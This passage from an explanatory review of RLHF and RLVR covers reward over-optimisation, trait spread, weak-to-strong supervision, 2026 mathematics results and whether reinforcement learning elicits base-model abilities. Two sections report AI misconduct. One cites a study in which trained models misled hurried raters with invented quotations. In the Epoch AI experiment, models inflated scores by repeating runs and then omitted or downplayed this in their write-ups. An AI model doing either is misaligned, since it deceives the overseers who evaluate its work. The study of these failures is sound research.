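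The constants a and b differ between the two methods and depend on factors such as the size of the proxy. In the first formula, a sets how fast quality rises at the start and b sets how soon it begins to decline. With a = 1 and b = 0.2, for instance, quality peaks at d = 2.5, and by d = 5 the whole gain is gone. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results for up to 1,000 responses, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

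Random error in the proxy explains only part of this. If true quality and the proxy's error are independent, follow bell curves and vary by the same amount, a response that the proxy scores 2 points above average is, on average, only 1 point above average in true quality. A higher proxy score would still mean higher expected quality, so the curve would flatten but never turn down. It did turn down, so the proxy's errors must have been of a worse kind, perhaps because strong optimisation reaches unusual text on which the proxy is badly wrong.

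Larger proxies and more comparisons both helped, although with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies hardly did better than chance. A larger policy gained less from the optimisation, but its quality peaked at almost the same distance from the starting model. The KL penalty had the same effect on true quality as stopping the training early, and it did not improve quality at any given distance. Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may depend on their training settings. In all of these experiments a model stood in for people, so the results show the shape of the curve but not where real raters' approval would peak.

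A follow-up from MIT examined how much more data helps. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the judge and trained proxies on up to 300,000 comparisons. With M for the number of comparisons and K for the KL divergence that training may use up, the gain in true quality grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}$$

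The logarithm appears because optimising against a proxy resembles picking the best of many random draws. M comparisons cover at most 2M responses, and the best of N draws from a bell curve lies about √(2 log N) standard deviations above the average. Going from ten thousand comparisons to a hundred million doubles log M, which raises the achievable gain by only 41%. The formula also suggests choosing the amount of training so that K grows in step with log M, because a smaller K wastes data and a larger one risks over-optimisation.

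An unhackable proxy would remove the problem, but Aouad and colleagues cite a 2022 result by Skalse and colleagues that leaves little hope of finding one. Except in trivial cases, such a proxy would have to rank all policies in the same order as the true reward, and anyone who knew the true reward well enough to build it would have little need for a proxy.

### Loss of variety

Preference training can also make a model's responses more alike, even when the reward is accurate. Suppose that a model answers a request for a story with one of ten stories, each 10% of the time, and that raters choose one story over each of the others 55% of the time. In the Bradley-Terry model, this preference is a reward difference of 0.2. With β = 0.04, the exact solution makes the favourite 148 times as probable as each of the others, so it makes up 94% of the output. Users who share the raters' taste would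 prefer another story in 45% of comparisons with the favourite, but they will see one only 6% of the time.

If raters had no preference, the exact solution would leave all ten stories at 10%. Mild training can increase variety, as it did at β = 1 in the three-response example from the previous section. Variety disappears when the reward differences are large compared with β. At β = 0.1 in the same example, the best response has a probability of more than 99.9%.

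InstructGPT showed some signs of this concentration. OpenAI tested for social bias by measuring how a model divides probability between two versions of a sentence, only one of which fits a stereotype. When told to be respectful, InstructGPT split the probability less evenly than without that instruction, and this seemed to happen whether or not the version it favoured fitted the stereotype. This evidence is indirect, because choosing between two given sentences is very different from writing a story. RLVR can also narrow a model's responses.

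### How a trait becomes more common

Training changes how often a model's responses show traits such as hedging and flattery. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition (TSD), a formal framework for measuring the training pressures behind such changes. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, developed it with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, and tested it on several reinforcement learning pipelines and models. Until now, people have mostly argued in words about why a trait spreads. The researchers want measurements that can test those arguments and find the causes of unwanted traits, so that developers can remove those traits at the source.

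The most basic pressure of this kind takes only a few lines of algebra. In an idealised small step of reinforcement learning, each response's probability changes in proportion to how far its reward lies above or below the average:

$$\Delta \pi(y) = s\,\pi(y)\,\big(r(y) - \bar r\big)$$

where s is the step size and r̄ is the policy's average reward. Let z(y) be 1 if a response has the trait and 0 if it doesn't. Adding up the changes over all responses with the trait gives the change in the trait's frequency p:

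$$\Delta p = s\,\big(\mathbb{E}[z\,r] - \mathbb{E}[z]\,\mathbb{E}[r]\big) = s\,\mathrm{Cov}(z, r)$$

The covariance is positive when responses with the trait receive more reward than average. The formula doesn't depend on whether the trait caused the reward or whether anyone intended to reward it.

Suppose a model opens 20% of its answers with a compliment to the user. A good answer gets a reward of 1 and a poor one gets 0, with or without a compliment. But compliments are more common in good answers, perhaps because the careful writers in the training text were also polite.

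| Kind of answer | Reward | Share before | Share after (β = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good, with compliment | 1 | 15% | 26% |
| Good, no compliment | 1 | 35% | 62% |
| Poor, with compliment | 0 | 5% | 1% |
| Poor, no compliment | 0 | 45% | 11% |

The covariance is 0.15 − 0.20 × 0.50 = 0.05, so a step of size 0.1 raises the share of compliments from 20% to 20.5%. By the end of training at β = 0.5, the share is about 28%, because compliments tended to appear in good answers.

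If raters also like compliments, and each one adds 0.5 to the reward, the covariance rises to 0.13 and compliments end up in 51% of answers. After one small optimisation step, the two cases are hard to tell apart, with compliments in 20.5% of answers without this preference and 21.3% with it. As optimisation gets stronger, compliments approach 100% with the preference, but without it they can never exceed 30%, the share of good answers that contained them at the start. Changing the raters' instructions could stop only the spread caused by the preference.

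The same formula appears in evolutionary theory as the selection part of the Price equation. *Cultural multilevel selection of institutions for sustainable social metabolism* (2026) applies the equation to human institutions, splitting the change in a trait's average into selection and transmission. Selection is the covariance of the trait with success, and transmission covers systematic differences between ancestors and their descendants.

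All of a language model's responses depend on the same parameters, so an update to one response also changes the probabilities of others, which does not happen in the idealised step. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026), an analysis of RLVR, gives an equation for how a response's probability changes. The equation adds up contributions from the rewards of other responses, including responses to other prompts, and has terms for random noise. A trait can therefore spread to situations where nobody rewarded anything like it. Some researchers worry that this could lead a model that learns to cheat on its tasks to misbehave more broadly.

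### Whether feedback changes only style

If training mostly makes some existing responses more common and others rarer, it may add little to what the base model could already do. Lambert's view that preference training mainly changes style is a moderate version of this idea. A stronger version, the superficial alignment hypothesis, is that a model gets nearly all its knowledge and skill from its original text training, and that later tuning teaches it which format and tone to use.

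Much of the InstructGPT evidence fits the idea that training on human feedback brings out abilities a model already has. Adding a few examples to GPT-3's prompt, with no further training, cut InstructGPT's win rate over it from 85% to 71%, so part of InstructGPT's advantage lay in things GPT-3 could already do. For the largest model, the reinforcement learning stage took less than 2% of the computing power that OpenAI had used to train GPT-3. InstructGPT's use of toxic language also seems to depend on the register the prompt asks for. When the prompt asked for respectful language, InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3. Without that request the two were about equal, and when the prompt asked for toxic text, InstructGPT's output was much more toxic than GPT-3's.

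But the content of the answers also changed. On tasks such as summarising, where the answer should use only the supplied text, Ouyang and colleagues found that GPT-3 made things up 41% of the time and InstructGPT 21%. That matters far more to a user than tone does. A defender of the hypothesis could reply that GPT-3 could already stick to the text and merely did so less often. The drop in reading comprehension and translation scores and the rise in DeepSeek-V3's benchmark scores are harder to describe as changes of style, although human preferences were not the only source of DeepSeek-V3's rewards.

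So the hypothesis accounts fairly well for a model's capabilities but poorly for the consequences of training it on human feedback. The withdrawn version of GPT-4o presumably contained about as much knowledge as the version it replaced, but its responses encouraged people to act on impulse.

Tuning can also change more than the format of a model's answers. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train a model on a small set of realistic conversations in fields such as health, law and engineering. Each conversation put pressure on a trait such as honesty, openness to correction or concern for human welfare. The model also improved in fields and tasks outside the training data. The base model may well have been able to produce all the better answers already, but training that changed only format and tone would not have made it more honest in situations it had never trained on.

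## Whether a model can surpass the people who rate it

The contractors who ranked InstructGPT's answers improved the model a great deal, but they could reward only what they noticed. This seems to limit how good RLHF can make a model, when the yardstick is the skill of its raters:

1. The reward depends only on differences between responses that raters can detect.
2. Training makes a response more probable only if it earns a higher reward.
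3. Therefore training cannot make a model better than its raters.

The conclusion doesn't follow from the premises, which imply at most that training can't improve a model in ways its raters can't detect. That limit depends on how well the raters judge, and people can often judge a performance they couldn't give, as when a weak chess player sees who won a game between two masters.

A group of raters can also judge better than any of its members. If 15 raters each pick the better of two answers 70% of the time, and their errors are independent, the majority picks the better answer 95% of the time. A reward model fitted to all their choices benefits in much the same way. Shared errors don't cancel out, however. If a common misconception leads each rater to pick the better answer only 40% of the time, the majority picks it only 21% of the time.

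### Teaching a skill that the raters lack

Before anyone applied the method to large language models, OpenAI and DeepMind researchers tested it on tasks that people can recognise but not necessarily demonstrate. One task in *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) was a backflip by Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, which nobody can demonstrate with their own body.

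The robot began with random movements. A person watched pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and picked the clip that came closer to a backflip. A reward model learned from these choices while the robot's policy trained on the reward model's latest predictions. To save human effort, the program ran several reward models and showed the person the pairs on which their predictions differed most. After 900 comparisons, made in less than an hour, the robot could do a backflip, land upright and do another.

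The evidence for the backflip is a video, and the researchers did the rating themselves. To measure performance more reliably, they also used tasks with a known score, which they hid from the policy. On eight simulated robotics tasks, training on 700 human comparisons worked nearly as well as training on the true score. On one of these tasks, human choices worked better than choices computed from the true score, apparently because raters were told to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright.

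Results on Atari games were more mixed, and seem to have depended a lot on how well people could judge short clips of play. In the racing game Enduro, raters rewarded any progress towards overtaking another car, and the policy did better than one trained with the same kind of algorithm on the game's own score. In Q*bert, the policy never learned to beat the first level from human feedback, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing.

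Christiano and colleagues thought it unclear how anyone would write a reward by hand for behaviour such as a backflip. *Learning from Observations Using a Single Video Demonstration and Human Feedback* (2019) later used a hand-coded backflip reward as one of its baselines, which shows that such a reward can be written. In that test, learning from preferences produced only one backflip with 350 comparisons. The original experiment therefore shows that people can teach a skill they can't perform, but it doesn't show that the skill was impossible to specify in code.

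### Summaries that people preferred to human ones

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) applied the method to summarization, a language task that people can both perform and judge. It used Reddit posts whose writers had added a short summary. Raters compared 64,832 pairs of summaries, and OpenAI used these comparisons to train models by much the same procedure it later used for InstructGPT. Raters then compared each policy's summaries with the ones people had written.

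A model with 1.3 billion parameters won 61% of these comparisons after training on human feedback. A model ten times as large, trained only to imitate the human summaries, won 43%. A feedback-trained model with 6.7 billion parameters did better than both. Its summaries tended to be longer than the human ones, and raters may have liked the extra length itself, but it still won about 65% of the time after an adjustment for length. Raters gave its summaries the top score for overall quality 45% of the time, compared with 23% for the human summaries.

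RLHF may succeed partly by making a model more consistent. Imitation training rewards a model for reproducing the whole range of human summaries, including the poor ones, while training on comparisons lets it favour the good ones. Suppose a model's summaries vary in quality exactly as people's do, and training leaves only the best tenth. The model would then beat a randomly chosen human summary at least 90% of the time, without writing anything better than people's best.

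The human summaries in this experiment were also a modest standard, since Reddit users had written them quickly for other readers. Raters made the final comparisons too, so those comparisons can't show that the model surpassed the raters' judgement. That judgement can fail, as it did in an earlier project on the same task. Raters there liked summaries that mostly copied sentences from the post, and the model learned to copy, but the researchers thought the results were fairly poor. Stiennon and colleagues responded by training their raters, answering their questions and monitoring their work. Their raters then agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, about as often as the researchers agreed with one another.

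### Wrong answers that became more convincing

The ceiling argument does hold where raters can't tell right answers from wrong ones. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied two such tasks in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. In the first, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. In the second, it wrote a program to solve a problem. The researchers could score both tasks without the raters, by comparing the model's choices with answers agreed by people who had no time limit and by running its programs through a full set of tests.

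They used PPO to train models with 7 billion parameters. For the reading task, they tried two reward models. One was trained on careful evaluations of answers and arguments, made without a time limit, and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots. For programming, they had too little human data to train a reward model. People in a pilot study typically checked a program with two or three simple tests, so a program received a reward of 1 if it passed the two simplest tests and 0 otherwise.

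New raters then judged the models' answers from before and after RLHF without knowing which was which. They had ten minutes for each program and three minutes for each reading question, although most people would need about 15 minutes just to read the passage. They earned more for correct judgements.

| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval | Raters' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers that raters accepted, before and after |
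|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, careful evaluations | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, general preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | up 18.3 points |

The share of correct answers hardly changed. Approval rose because raters accepted more of the wrong answers, and in one case their accuracy fell below chance. The trained models selected or invented supporting quotations and made consistent arguments for false conclusions. Their programs became harder to read and contained fewer of the mistakes that people usually look for. As with sycophancy, nobody had tried to train this behaviour.

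Training made the raters worse at judging here, whereas the ceiling argument treats their judgement as fixed. The first row of the table is the most worrying, because that reward came from people who had taken their time. But the models were small and the time limits severe, and raters with an hour per passage would presumably have caught more of the errors. The reward in the programming task came from a stand-in for hurried raters, so that result mainly shows what happens when the tests are too easy.

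### Weak supervisors and strong students

A model has already learned from text before RLHF begins, and that knowledge might let it improve on flawed supervision. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns and colleagues at OpenAI tested this by using a small model in place of the human rater. They trained the small model on correct answers to a task and had it label new examples. They then trained a much larger model, the student, on those labels, including the mistakes. To measure how well the student could have done, they trained a second copy of the large model on correct labels.

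They measured success by the share of the performance gap that the student recovered:

$$\text{share recovered} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{supervisor}}{\text{large model with correct labels} - \text{supervisor}}$$

If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 72% and the large model trained on correct labels 80%, the student has recovered 12 of 20 points, or 60% of the gap. A student that copied its supervisor perfectly would also score 60% and recover none of the gap.

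The results varied by task. On 22 language-understanding tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when supervised by a model at the level of the much older GPT-2, and nearly 80% when the training objective also reinforced the student's confidence in its own predictions. On chess puzzles, students recovered almost nothing from the weakest supervisors but over 40% when the supervisor was closer to them in size. Students usually recovered only about 10% when predicting which chatbot answer people would prefer. This low result is the most relevant one here because the reward model does the same task in RLHF.

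A student can do better than its supervisor because some of the supervisor's mistakes are hard to learn. A large model may already have a good grasp of what the task is about, and random mistakes don't fit it. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) puts this in mathematical form. Under certain assumptions, and with a suitable measure of error,

$$\text{student's error} \le \text{supervisor's error} - \text{disagreement between the two}$$

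If the supervisor's error is 0.10 and the disagreement is 0.04, the student's error is at most 0.06. The student gains by not copying some of the supervisor's mistakes, so a student that can learn every mistake has no guaranteed advantage. The same analysis implies that training the student for too long is harmful, because the student starts to fit the supervisor's errors. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) tries to reduce this problem by using the supervisor's labels only on questions that the student seems unable to answer itself.

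These experiments show that a model can outperform its supervisor, but they probably overstate how well the method works. The large model's training data included a great deal of text by people who could do the tasks, so the model was capable of good answers. No such text exists for problems that no person can solve. Human errors may also be easier to copy than a small model's, because people share many misconceptions and repeat them in the text that language models learn from.

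### Proofs that a computer can check

Automatic checks, as in RLVR, avoid the problem because they reward a correct answer whether or not any person could recognise it as correct. The limit then depends on what the checker can verify, which in mathematics is a lot. Lean is a programming language in which people and AI systems can write proofs precisely enough for a computer to check every step. A person still has to check that the formal statement of the theorem means what it should, but the statement is usually far shorter than the proof.

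The strongest evidence that AI can go beyond human skill comes from mathematics in 2026. On 6 October, OpenAI published an unreleased model's results on open problems in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, with Lean versions of many of the proofs. The average result took about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, OpenAI's premium service. Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) reports that OpenAI said almost all of the results came from a single AI agent responding to a single prompt.

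One of the results concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The model proved that the function has no zeros with a real part above 7/8. Mathematicians had previously ruled out zeros only in a narrowing sliver of that region. The paper runs to 199 pages, but the formal statement that a person has to check is nine lines long (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026, *On mass-produced math*).

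Leech and colleagues counted 372 problems in the release, out of about 4,000 that OpenAI had given the model. The model fully solved 63% of the 372 and settled special cases of another 27%. Only 78 of the results were counterexamples, so the model did more than find exceptions to other people's conjectures. Complete proofs in Lean, which a computer can check, accompanied 42% of the results. Such checks are useful, since OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others within days.

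On 26 October, OpenAI announced a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about waves, in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee, proved the Riemann hypothesis while working with internal versions of the company's Claude models. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, the pseudonymous writer djbinder (2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 had been solved in the previous six months, more than were solved between 1992 and 2025, when the most in any one year was four.

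The best mathematicians had failed to solve these problems, so solving them takes more than an ordinary rater's skill. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), a collection of responses to the October release, Tim Santens wrote that he had thought the zeta function result "was complete science fiction." The proofs also draw heavily on human work. Roman Sauer found that OpenAI's solutions to two very different problems both used a technique from a paper he had co-written, though he still called the solutions deeply creative. A model can therefore surpass every mathematician at finding proofs while relying on methods that mathematicians invented.

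The kind of training that made this possible is harder to identify. In *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, a statement of 21 September, OpenAI said it had begun training a new internal model on 28 August and that the model had already resolved more than 100 long-standing problems. The October results appear to come from the same model. OpenAI doesn't explain in its announcements what data it used, what it rewarded, or how much of the training involved human preferences, automatic checks or Lean. Anthropic hasn't published the full training methods for Claude either.

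RLVR is a natural guess for the method responsible, since mathematics suits it so well, and there is no public evidence that RLHF was responsible. A reliable checker also helps after training, because it lets people keep the successes without judging every failure themselves. OpenAI's model produced nothing worth releasing on about nine in ten of the problems it received.

Even a perfect checker can't show which theorems are worth proving or what a proof means. OpenAI describes its later manuscripts as "a form of raw research data" and asked outside experts to organise groups to understand them. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) expects that mathematicians who understood the new ideas could use them in many ways, some of practical value. He sees this as a reason to keep human understanding at the centre of mathematics, unless people are happy to leave that to AI as well.

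### An attempt to invent a training method

The gains are much less impressive in a test of AI research. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which the research group Epoch AI asked two models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, to invent a post-training method that would beat a strong existing one. Epoch AI compared the models' results with those of Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a method in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Human researchers had published SDPO too recently for either model to have seen it.

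Each model had 3,000 hours of processor time and no internet access. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement, but it made training much slower. Adjusted for speed, the figure was 15%, and even that gain seems to have come from copying older methods. In the full report, Owen (2026) puts Fable 5 at 2%, effectively no improvement.

Knowing the human idea didn't solve the problem. GPT-6 Astra, a newer model whose training data probably included the SDPO paper, got the best score by partly rebuilding the method but still fell short of the original. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several disappointing experiments. Owen and Bye conclude that these models are limited by their ability to carry out ideas as well as to come up with them.

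The task had a numerical score, so the absence of an automatic check can't explain the failure. The problem was probably that the score was noisy and took a lot of computing to obtain. Lean either accepts or rejects a proof, whereas a training run takes many hours of computing and its result depends partly on luck. Both models exploited that luck by repeating nearly identical runs and keeping the best scores, and their reasoning showed that they recognised this would inflate the results. Sol's write-up didn't mention the repeats, and Fable 5's mentioned them only in passing. Epoch AI's researchers had to check the work themselves to find out how little effect the methods had.

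This was one task, and the two models were not the ones behind the mathematical results. They were also compared with SDPO, a published success that most human researchers would probably not have matched either with the same processor time. The result is evidence that AI systems cannot yet replace the best human researchers in this field, but it doesn't show that human skill limits what they can achieve.

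## The case that reinforcement learning only brings out what the base model can do

When a model solves more problems after reinforcement learning, the training may only have elicited an ability that the base model already had. Acquisition instead means gaining an ability that no reasonable prompt could have brought out of the base model within a practical number of attempts. This distinction depends on what the base model can do, not on how the trained model compares with people. A model could outperform every living mathematician and still have acquired no new ability from reinforcement learning, if its base model could already do the same occasionally.

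### Counting successes over many attempts

Researchers usually try to separate the two with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves in at least one of k attempts. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success is

$$1 - (1-p)^k$$

A model that succeeds 1% of the time will therefore solve the problem within 256 attempts 92% of the time.

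Training can push pass@1 and pass@256 in opposite directions. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 1% of the time, and training raises one rate to 60% and lowers the other to 0.01%. Pass@1 rises from 1% to 30%. Pass@256 falls from 92% to about 51%, because the trained model almost always solves one problem within 256 attempts and almost never solves the other.

The trained model is far better for someone who asks a question once, but someone with a reliable checker, such as Lean for proofs, could do better with the base model by running it 256 times and keeping the answers that pass.

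Making exactly k attempts gives a noisy estimate of pass@k, so researchers usually draw a larger number n, count the c correct ones and calculate how often a random k of them would include a success:

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

With 2 correct answers in 10 attempts, for example, pass@3 is 53%.

### Base models that catch up

The best-known evidence for elicitation comes from Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They compared models before and after RLVR on six sets of mathematics problems, three of programming problems and two of problems with images. Most of the models were from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, and one was Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. Reinforcement learning had started directly from the base model in the mathematics tests, and from a model that could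 already follow instructions in the others. They gave both versions of each model the same prompts, without worked examples.

The trained models solved more problems when each model had one attempt per problem. As the number of attempts grew into the tens or hundreds, the base models caught up and usually overtook them. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version at 128 attempts.

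Yue and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter model themselves, using GRPO on 2,000 competition problems, and tested it on 821 others:

| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
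| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Pass@1 on the training problems more than quadrupled while pass@256 slowly fell. The fall was much smaller than the gain, and it did not occur in every test. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, the base model solved 96.2% within 256 attempts. Models trained with each of the six reinforcement learning algorithms that Yue and colleagues tried scored slightly higher, at up to 97.4%. Longer training with GRPO then lowered its figure to 95.4%.

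The trained models also solved few problems that their starting models had missed. On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a hard competition for high-school students, a 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. Its trained version solved 19, all among the same 23. In a sample of programming problems, a trained model solved 20, and its starting model had solved all but one of those.

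Distillation, in which a model learns to imitate a stronger model's responses, did widen the range of problems a model could solve. A 7-billion-parameter model that had imitated DeepSeek-R1's long solutions solved more problems than its base model at every number of attempts. Model size therefore doesn't explain why RLVR failed to do the same. A more likely explanation is that RLVR trains a model only on its own attempts, whereas distillation trains it on text it would rarely have written itself. Yue and colleagues left open whether a model given much more reinforcement learning would eventually overtake its base model.

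### Right answers from wrong reasoning

Pass@k counts lucky guesses as successes. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program that picked numbers at random would guess the right one within 1,024 attempts 64% of the time. A base model that tries many different answers could look capable for a similar reason.

Yue and colleagues anticipated this problem and read each model's solutions to the hardest problems it had solved, those with a success rate below 5%. The base model had solved 25 such problems in GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and had reasoned correctly at least once on 24. For AIME, they first removed questions that the model could sometimes answer without showing any reasoning. The base model had solved seven hard problems among the rest, and they judged its reasoning correct at least once on five and set one aside as ambiguous. The programming results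 support their case better, because the curves had much the same shape and a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck.

One base-model solution that they print as an example of correct reasoning shows how hard these checks are. The problem is to find how many of 900 residents own all four listed objects. The model gets a negative number, rejects it as impossible and starts again. Its second attempt leads to a false equation. Its third gives the right answer, 73, but only because two mistakes cancel out. The model adds four numbers to get 1,924 instead of 2,024, and subtracts 805 instead of 905.

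Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, proposed a stricter measure that counts an attempt only if both the answer and the reasoning are correct. They used an AI model to judge the reasoning and checked its reliability by hand. On this measure, a 32-billion-parameter model trained with RLVR scored higher than its base model at every number of attempts up to 1,024. They concluded that the apparent loss of ability came from the earlier measure.

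They also explain how a reward for final answers can improve reasoning that nobody checks. Suppose a model reasons correctly in 20% of its attempts, and correct reasoning leads to the right answer 90% of the time and faulty reasoning 10% of the time. If the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the average reward is 0.26. Attempts with correct reasoning average 0.64 more than that, and those with faulty reasoning average 0.16 less, so training makes correct reasoning more common.

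This weakens the claim that RLVR narrows what a model can do in mathematics. It is much weaker evidence that RLVR adds anything, because the explanation depends on the model already reasoning correctly some of the time. The AI judge may also have graded a trained model's tidier solutions more leniently.

### Reflection before reinforcement learning

DeepSeek made a version of R1, called R1-Zero, by applying RLVR to a base model with no imitation stage. Its responses began to include reflection, such as rechecking a step or giving up on one approach and trying another. DeepSeek had given it no examples of this, so many people took R1-Zero as proof that reinforcement learning can create new ways of reasoning.

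Several later studies, which Yue and colleagues cite, traced this behaviour back to base models. For example, a base model wrote the solution about the 900 residents, including the two fresh starts. That response was not typical. Yue and colleagues picked their examples by hand from 2,048 samples on the hardest AIME questions. A user who asked a base model one question would seldom see it reflect.

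### Opening words that set off reasoning

If a base model already has an ability, a small change to the start of its response might be enough to bring it out. In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) supplied the first two tokens of each response and let the base model write the rest. For Olmo-3-7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, the first token was a full stop with a paragraph break and the second was the word "Okay".

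This raised the model's accuracy on MATH-500 from 42% to 78%, compared with 75% for the version trained with reinforcement learning. Starting with "Alright" and a comma raised the accuracy of a larger model, Qwen3-14B, from 72% to 87%. The words contain no advice about mathematics, and the experiment changed none of the models' parameters.

To find these cues, Wang and colleagues listed the 20 openings that a model was most likely to write and chose the one that led to the most agreement among its sampled answers, which they could do without knowing the correct answers. The choice of opening mattered, since ten random ones left Olmo's accuracy between 27% and 47%. The cue also made responses longer, but it still helped when the researchers cut all responses to the same length.

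In their own training runs, reinforcement learning made the same openings more common. The probability of the cue rose from 14% to 65% in Olmo and from 4% to 58% in Qwen3-14B, while the models' later choices changed much less. Much of what reinforcement learning did in these runs was make the models start their responses in a way that already worked.

The cues get their effect from the training data. The late stage of Olmo's text training included many AI-written solutions to problems, and 83% of them began with "Okay." Wang and colleagues replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout a 10-billion-token sample of this data and repeated that stage of training. When they then started the model's responses with "Chicken," it scored 37.2% on MATH-500. With the same opening, a model trained on the unedited data responded to one problem by making up a different one about chicken nuggets, and it scored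 2.4% overall.

This is good evidence of elicitation, but it complicates the idea of a base model, because some of the AI-written solutions probably came from models trained with reinforcement learning. If so, Olmo learned by imitation what reinforcement learning had first taught another model, and its success with "Okay" can't show that reinforcement learning never creates such abilities. Wang and colleagues also found that none of the openings they tested worked for Llama-3.1-8B.

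### Borrowing a few of the trained model's choices

On harder problems, the opening of a response seems to matter less. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, tested the base model Qwen3-4B on 120 AIME problems, on which reinforcement learning had raised its accuracy from 10.0% to 19.3%. Making the base model start its responses with "Alright," as the trained model does, recovered 35% of the gain.

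They then ran both models side by side while the base model generated text. Where the two models' most probable next tokens differed, at about 4% of positions, they used the trained model's token. They used the base model's token everywhere else. This recovered 90.5% of the gain.

| How the response was written | Solved per attempt | Solved within 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0% | 30.0% |
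| Base model, starting with "Alright" | 13.2% | 35.0% |
| The same, with the base model's own top choice wherever the models differ | 14.7% | 36.7% |
| Base model, with the trained model's choice wherever the models differ | 18.4% | 43.3% |
| Trained model | 19.3% | 40.0% |

That 4% amounted to about 240 borrowed changes in each successful response to the problems that the base model had always failed. Three quarters of these were ordinary changes of wording. Few were pauses such as "Wait", the most recognisable sign of reflection, though the trained model wrote that word 5.7 times per response, compared with 0.3 for the base model. When Zhang and colleagues inserted "Wait" into the base model's responses by a fixed rule, accuracy fell to 4.5%. Apparently a pause helps when it comes at the right moment, which the trained model is much better at choosing.

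The experiment therefore supports elicitation less than the 4% figure suggests. It shows that the base model can continue well from good choices, but a model trained with reinforcement learning made those choices.

It also suggests that a model can make better choices without its responses becoming less varied. With 256 attempts, the base model and the trained model each solved about 61% of the problems, while the combination solved 67.5%. The combination's lead was statistically significant over the trained model but not over the base model. Running two models at every step also takes more compute than running one.

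### Why the two studies disagree about openings

AIME problems are harder than those in MATH-500, but that can't be the whole explanation. Wang and colleagues also tested their cues on the 2024 AIME, where "Alright" raised Qwen3-14B's score from 10.1% to 30.0%, about as high as the trained version's.

The studies also set different limits on response length, which probably matters more. Wang and colleagues allowed almost 32,000 tokens, while Zhang and colleagues allowed 8,192. Responses from Zhang and colleagues' trained model already averaged about 6,500 tokens, so the limit may have cut off some of the long reasoning that a good opening leads to.

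"Alright" may also have been the wrong cue for the smaller model. Zhang and colleagues used it because their trained model used it. Wang and colleagues' search method picks "To determine" for Qwen3-4B, and "Alright" is not among that model's 20 most likely openings.

Finally, the two groups compared their cues with different training runs. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B for 300 steps, which mainly changed how it opened its responses, so the right opening could recover most of the gain. Zhang and colleagues used a model trained on other problems for 460 steps, and more of what it learned seems to have affected choices later in its responses. Nobody has varied these factors one at a time, so it isn't clear how much each contributes.

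### Changes inside the model

All of this evidence comes from the text that models write. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (Du, Tang and colleagues, 2026) instead examines a model's internal activity, using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks this activity into separate features, many of which people can interpret. In a model with 1.5 billion parameters, a short period of reinforcement learning substantially changed only about ten features. The ones it strengthened involved things such as arithmetic symbols, breaks between steps and the formatting of formulas.

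When Du and colleagues added the strengthened features to the untrained model's activity, its accuracy rose from 5.0% to 19.2%, slightly above the trained model's 17.5%. But this score counted only answers in the required format. Accuracy changed much less when they ignored the format, so most of the gain came from presenting answers properly. A further 2,000 steps of training did improve the model's reasoning, raising its accuracy regardless of format from 30% to 41%.

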